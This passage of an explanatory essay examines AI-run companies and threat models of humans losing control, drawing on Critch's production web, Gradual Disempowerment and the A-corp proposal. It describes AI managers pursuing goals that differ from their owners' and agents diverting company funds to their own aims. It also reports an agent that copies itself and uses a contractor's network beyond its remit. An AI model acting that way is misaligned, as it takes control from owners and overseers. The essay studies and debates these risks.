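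The first companies without human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks, and their human boards do much of the managing. Over the next few years, software replaces managers in a great many companies that still have human directors and some human workers. Cheap general-purpose robots then take over much of the remaining physical work. In 2041 only two small countries allow boards without humans, but many people who hold the required posts are becoming directors in name only as they leave more of the work to AI. A few companies have no human control even in theory.

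The essay ends by describing its scenario as "not a prediction" but one way the future might go. Parts of the scenario already resemble Luna's shop, which has human workers, an AI manager and people who do the work of a board, although it loses money. The law could change faster than in the scenario, since Delaware's draft would allow companies without boards of their own well before 2032. The scenario has few companies with no human control, which seems plausible because a founder who gives up ownership also gives up the profit.

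By 2041, the automated companies in the essay cause less harm that people can sue over, on average, than the human-run companies they replaced. But the risk of a rare fault in software they share could cancel out this advantage. Suppose 1,000 human-run companies each cause $1 million of harm a year, or $1 billion in total. Automated companies halve that to $500 million, but they share software that has a 1% chance each year of a fault costing $50 billion. That risk adds $500 million a year in expected harm, so the expected total is the same for both groups. Yet there is about a 90% chance of no fault in the first ten years, during which the automated companies would look twice as safe. Some governments in the essay worry about such mass errors and support a variety of management software, while other places depend on a single kind.

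Misconduct also continues. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make the suppliers of management software liable if their services help a company break the law. The main suppliers then refuse to provide such help, but some small ones still do. When the authorities catch a client, the small supplier goes bankrupt, but its owners still expect to profit from the business overall. This is the same problem as with the uninsured taxi, except that the company with too few assets now supplies the software.

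### The production web

People in the 2041 essay are uneasy but can still break up monopolies and pass laws. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes people losing control altogether in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021). In his main story, competing technology firms sell software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

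In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies strike deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities form a "production web" that no longer needs supplies from companies outside it. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the trail of payments. The companies still have directors, but the directors are overwhelmed and can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. The companies are hard to sue because they sell plenty of goods at very low prices. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies keep using up farmland, water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

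Critch tells the story in several versions to show that the order of events matters little. Software may replace engineers before managers, or banks may automate instead of losing their customers. He compares this with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who walks in front, and if one of them wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. In his story, competition to produce more keeps companies moving toward the same outcome, so correcting or shutting down one company would not be enough. He recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as giving each AI system better goals.

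The least convincing step is that the companies stop serving their shareholders. Critch says their aim is loosely to maximise production, but a company that makes steel nobody will pay for loses money. A manager faithful to the shareholders would close the mill and pay out the cash. If food became scarce, its price would rise, and profit-seeking companies would grow more of it.

In Critch's explanation, the companies' true objectives are opaque settings that their developers tuned to produce good business results in the software's early days. An agent can end up with a different goal from the one its owner stated, as Mona did when it avoided waste at the expense of the café's profit. But Mona's mistake cost money, so the owner had a reason to correct it. A company in the production web grows richer by following its mistaken goal, so its directors may see nothing to correct until much later.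 The scenario requires many companies to make compatible mistakes that all look like success. Shared software makes this more likely, but it still seems a lot to assume.

### An economy that needs fewer workers

The argument that high prices would increase the food supply also assumes that people have money to buy the food. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions that assumption. Its argument does not require any AI system to seize power or any company to disobey its owner.

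These scenarios start from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee, for example, because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI replaces most workers, companies no longer need people as staff, and people who have lost their wages matter less as customers.

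Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and pays $60 billion of it to workers. Automation triples output to $300 billion, but the workers' share falls from 60% to 20%. They still earn $60 billion and may be no poorer, but they have much less influence over what companies make. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If automated companies also bid up the price of land and energy, so that housing and food cost twice as much, the same $60 billion buys half as much housing and food. In the extreme case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs despite the country's high output.

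They expect the change to reinforce itself. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Students and companies have less reason to invest in skills that software may soon replace, which makes the software more necessary. A government funded by taxes on AI companies rather than on wages has less reason to listen to its citizens.

If people own the companies, the other $240 billion in the example goes to people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that dividends, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people well off. They doubt that these would keep people in charge, because AI systems might make decisions too quickly, and on too large a scale, for the owners to follow. Some AI systems might even own themselves, but it is easier to imagine a few people owning most of the companies and leaving nearly every decision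 to software.

### Who could still refuse

Shareholders, customers and governments would all keep some power over automated companies. A majority of shareholders could replace the software, or close the business and take the money. The owners of Luna's shop, for example, could end the experiment at short notice. But shareholders who are earning well have little reason to close a company that harms other people.

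Human customers can boycott a company, but companies in the production web mostly sell to each other, so a public boycott would affect them only slowly. Delaware's trial would have the same weakness on a small scale, because an AIC could not sell to consumers and so they could not boycott it.

Governments have the strongest powers, but these only help if the body that needs them has them. Waymo stopped its cars during a power cut when San Francisco's mayor asked, but refused a similar request from Austin's school district. Humans ran the company in both cases, and a legal order would have bound Waymo just as much if software had managed it.

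Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. In their account, he argues, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Drawing on a history of military technology, he compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to go through. Beliefs can also change events before a technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. He therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI might disrupt society before the AI itself does.

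Argentina's bill and Delaware's draft both drew opposition before any legislators had voted on them. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and reply that companies would spend part of their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Voters who act while governments still depend on their work and taxes have a good chance of keeping control, but the chance gets worse the longer they wait. Jedlička's objection makes an unopposed decline seem less likely, but opposition can fail or lead to the serious social conflict that he thinks these scenarios overlook.

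### People as owners, AI systems as managers

A court or regulator that wants to act against an automated company must first find out who did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a man who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the arrangement.

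Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which identifiable people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued. Each A-corp has a secret digital key, and the AI manager that holds it can issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the permission against a public registry before dealing with the agent. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require A-corps for AI agents that take significant actions in public. If registration were voluntary, a pedestrian could still be hit by an unregistered vehicle.

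An A-corp is responsible for everything any agent does with its permissions, and it can't argue that a junior agent went beyond its job. This is stricter than Delaware's draft, under which an AIC might escape a contract by pointing to its published purpose. The owners would normally have limited liability, though Arbel and colleagues are willing to change this if it works badly.

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI systems directly, because owners can't watch every decision. A fine deters a company only if whoever runs it cares about losing the money. An A-corp might contain thousands of agents with different aims, some of which would spend all the company's money on their own projects. The researchers expect two forces to solve this problem. The first is caution. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so a manager that holds the key will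 share it only with agents whose goals match its own. If one agent wants to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants Copenhagen, the first may let the second compare taxi prices but not buy the ticket.

The second force is competition. If a manager trusts the wrong agent, each side may rush to spend the company's money first, and the company fails. On this argument, the surviving companies will be those whose agents pursue one coherent set of goals and therefore take care to avoid fines.

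### What competition rewards

Competition would probably make A-corps more coherent on average, but it would leave some incoherent ones. Suppose founders create 100 coherent and 100 incoherent A-corps every year, and each year 5% of the coherent ones and 20% of the incoherent ones fail. The numbers would level off when failures equal new arrivals, at 2,000 coherent companies and 500 incoherent ones. A fifth of A-corps would then be incoherent, and 100 of these incoherent companies would fail every year, perhaps leaving suppliers unpaid.

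A coherent company may also pursue the wrong goal. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its most senior AI managers, which may differ from the owner's. They say in a footnote that an owner who discovers this could take out the assets and close the company. But if the company is doing well, the owner might prefer to let the AI spend some of the money on its own aims, as a kind of salary. Competition would then preserve a company whose manager only partly pursues the owner's goals.

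Competition could also preserve dangerous companies. Without insurance, a one-car taxi company that pays for extra safety checks has higher costs than a careless rival, which can charge less and may drive it out of business. The careless company has coherent goals and responds rationally to the law. Compulsory insurance priced to each taxi's risk would make the careful company cheaper to run than the careless one, so competition would favour the careful company.

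Courts can make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want judges to use this power aggressively. That would help when the owner is rich enough to pay. In response to fears of gradual disempowerment, they also argue that people could still vote to tax A-corps, keep AI out of critical sectors, or let a company grow only as it earns a record of good behaviour. These policies are sensible, but they don't answer Kulveit and colleagues' doubt that governments would keep responding to voters once they no longer depended on them.

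### Whether competition would remove directors

Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight will lose to rivals that hand over more control. In Critch's story and the 2041 essay, competition is the main reason people are removed. Competition certainly can remove people from routine decisions. A trading firm that asked a director to approve every order would miss most of its trades. Since the power cut, Waymo has arranged for its cars to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking an assistant.

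A board that meets four times a year doesn't slow down individual trades. Its cost matters more in a very small company. If a director charged 5,000 euros a year, the fee would take about 40% of the 12,000 euros that a single taxi earns before insurance. The same director could oversee 100 such companies for 50 euros each, but would have very little time for any of them. Competition may therefore push small companies to use nominal directors before it pushes them to have none.

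Competition sometimes favours more human involvement. Luna's shop and Mona's café lose money even with people to correct the agents' mistakes, so a rival with a capable human manager would probably beat them. Knight Capital's executives would have been far better off with a second technician and a working limit on losses. The pressure to remove people should therefore vary a great deal between industries. Critch himself cites research showing that companies have sometimes raced towards higher safety standards.

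Boards are most at risk of losing control where large decisions have to be made quickly. Suppose a manufacturer lets its software buy factories for up to $1 million, while the board needs two weeks to approve anything bigger. A rival raises its own limit to $5 million and wins the best of the larger deals. The first board responds with a limit of $10 million, and the rival follows. Each increase makes sense, but after a few more rounds few purchases need either board's approval, even if both boards would have preferred to keep their say.

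A government could prevent this by setting the same limit for every company, so that no board lost business by taking its time. In one of Critch's versions, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow faster, until the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. This threat is serious where businesses can easily move, but a city can require human directors for its taxi companies without losing the service, as long as fares cover their cost.
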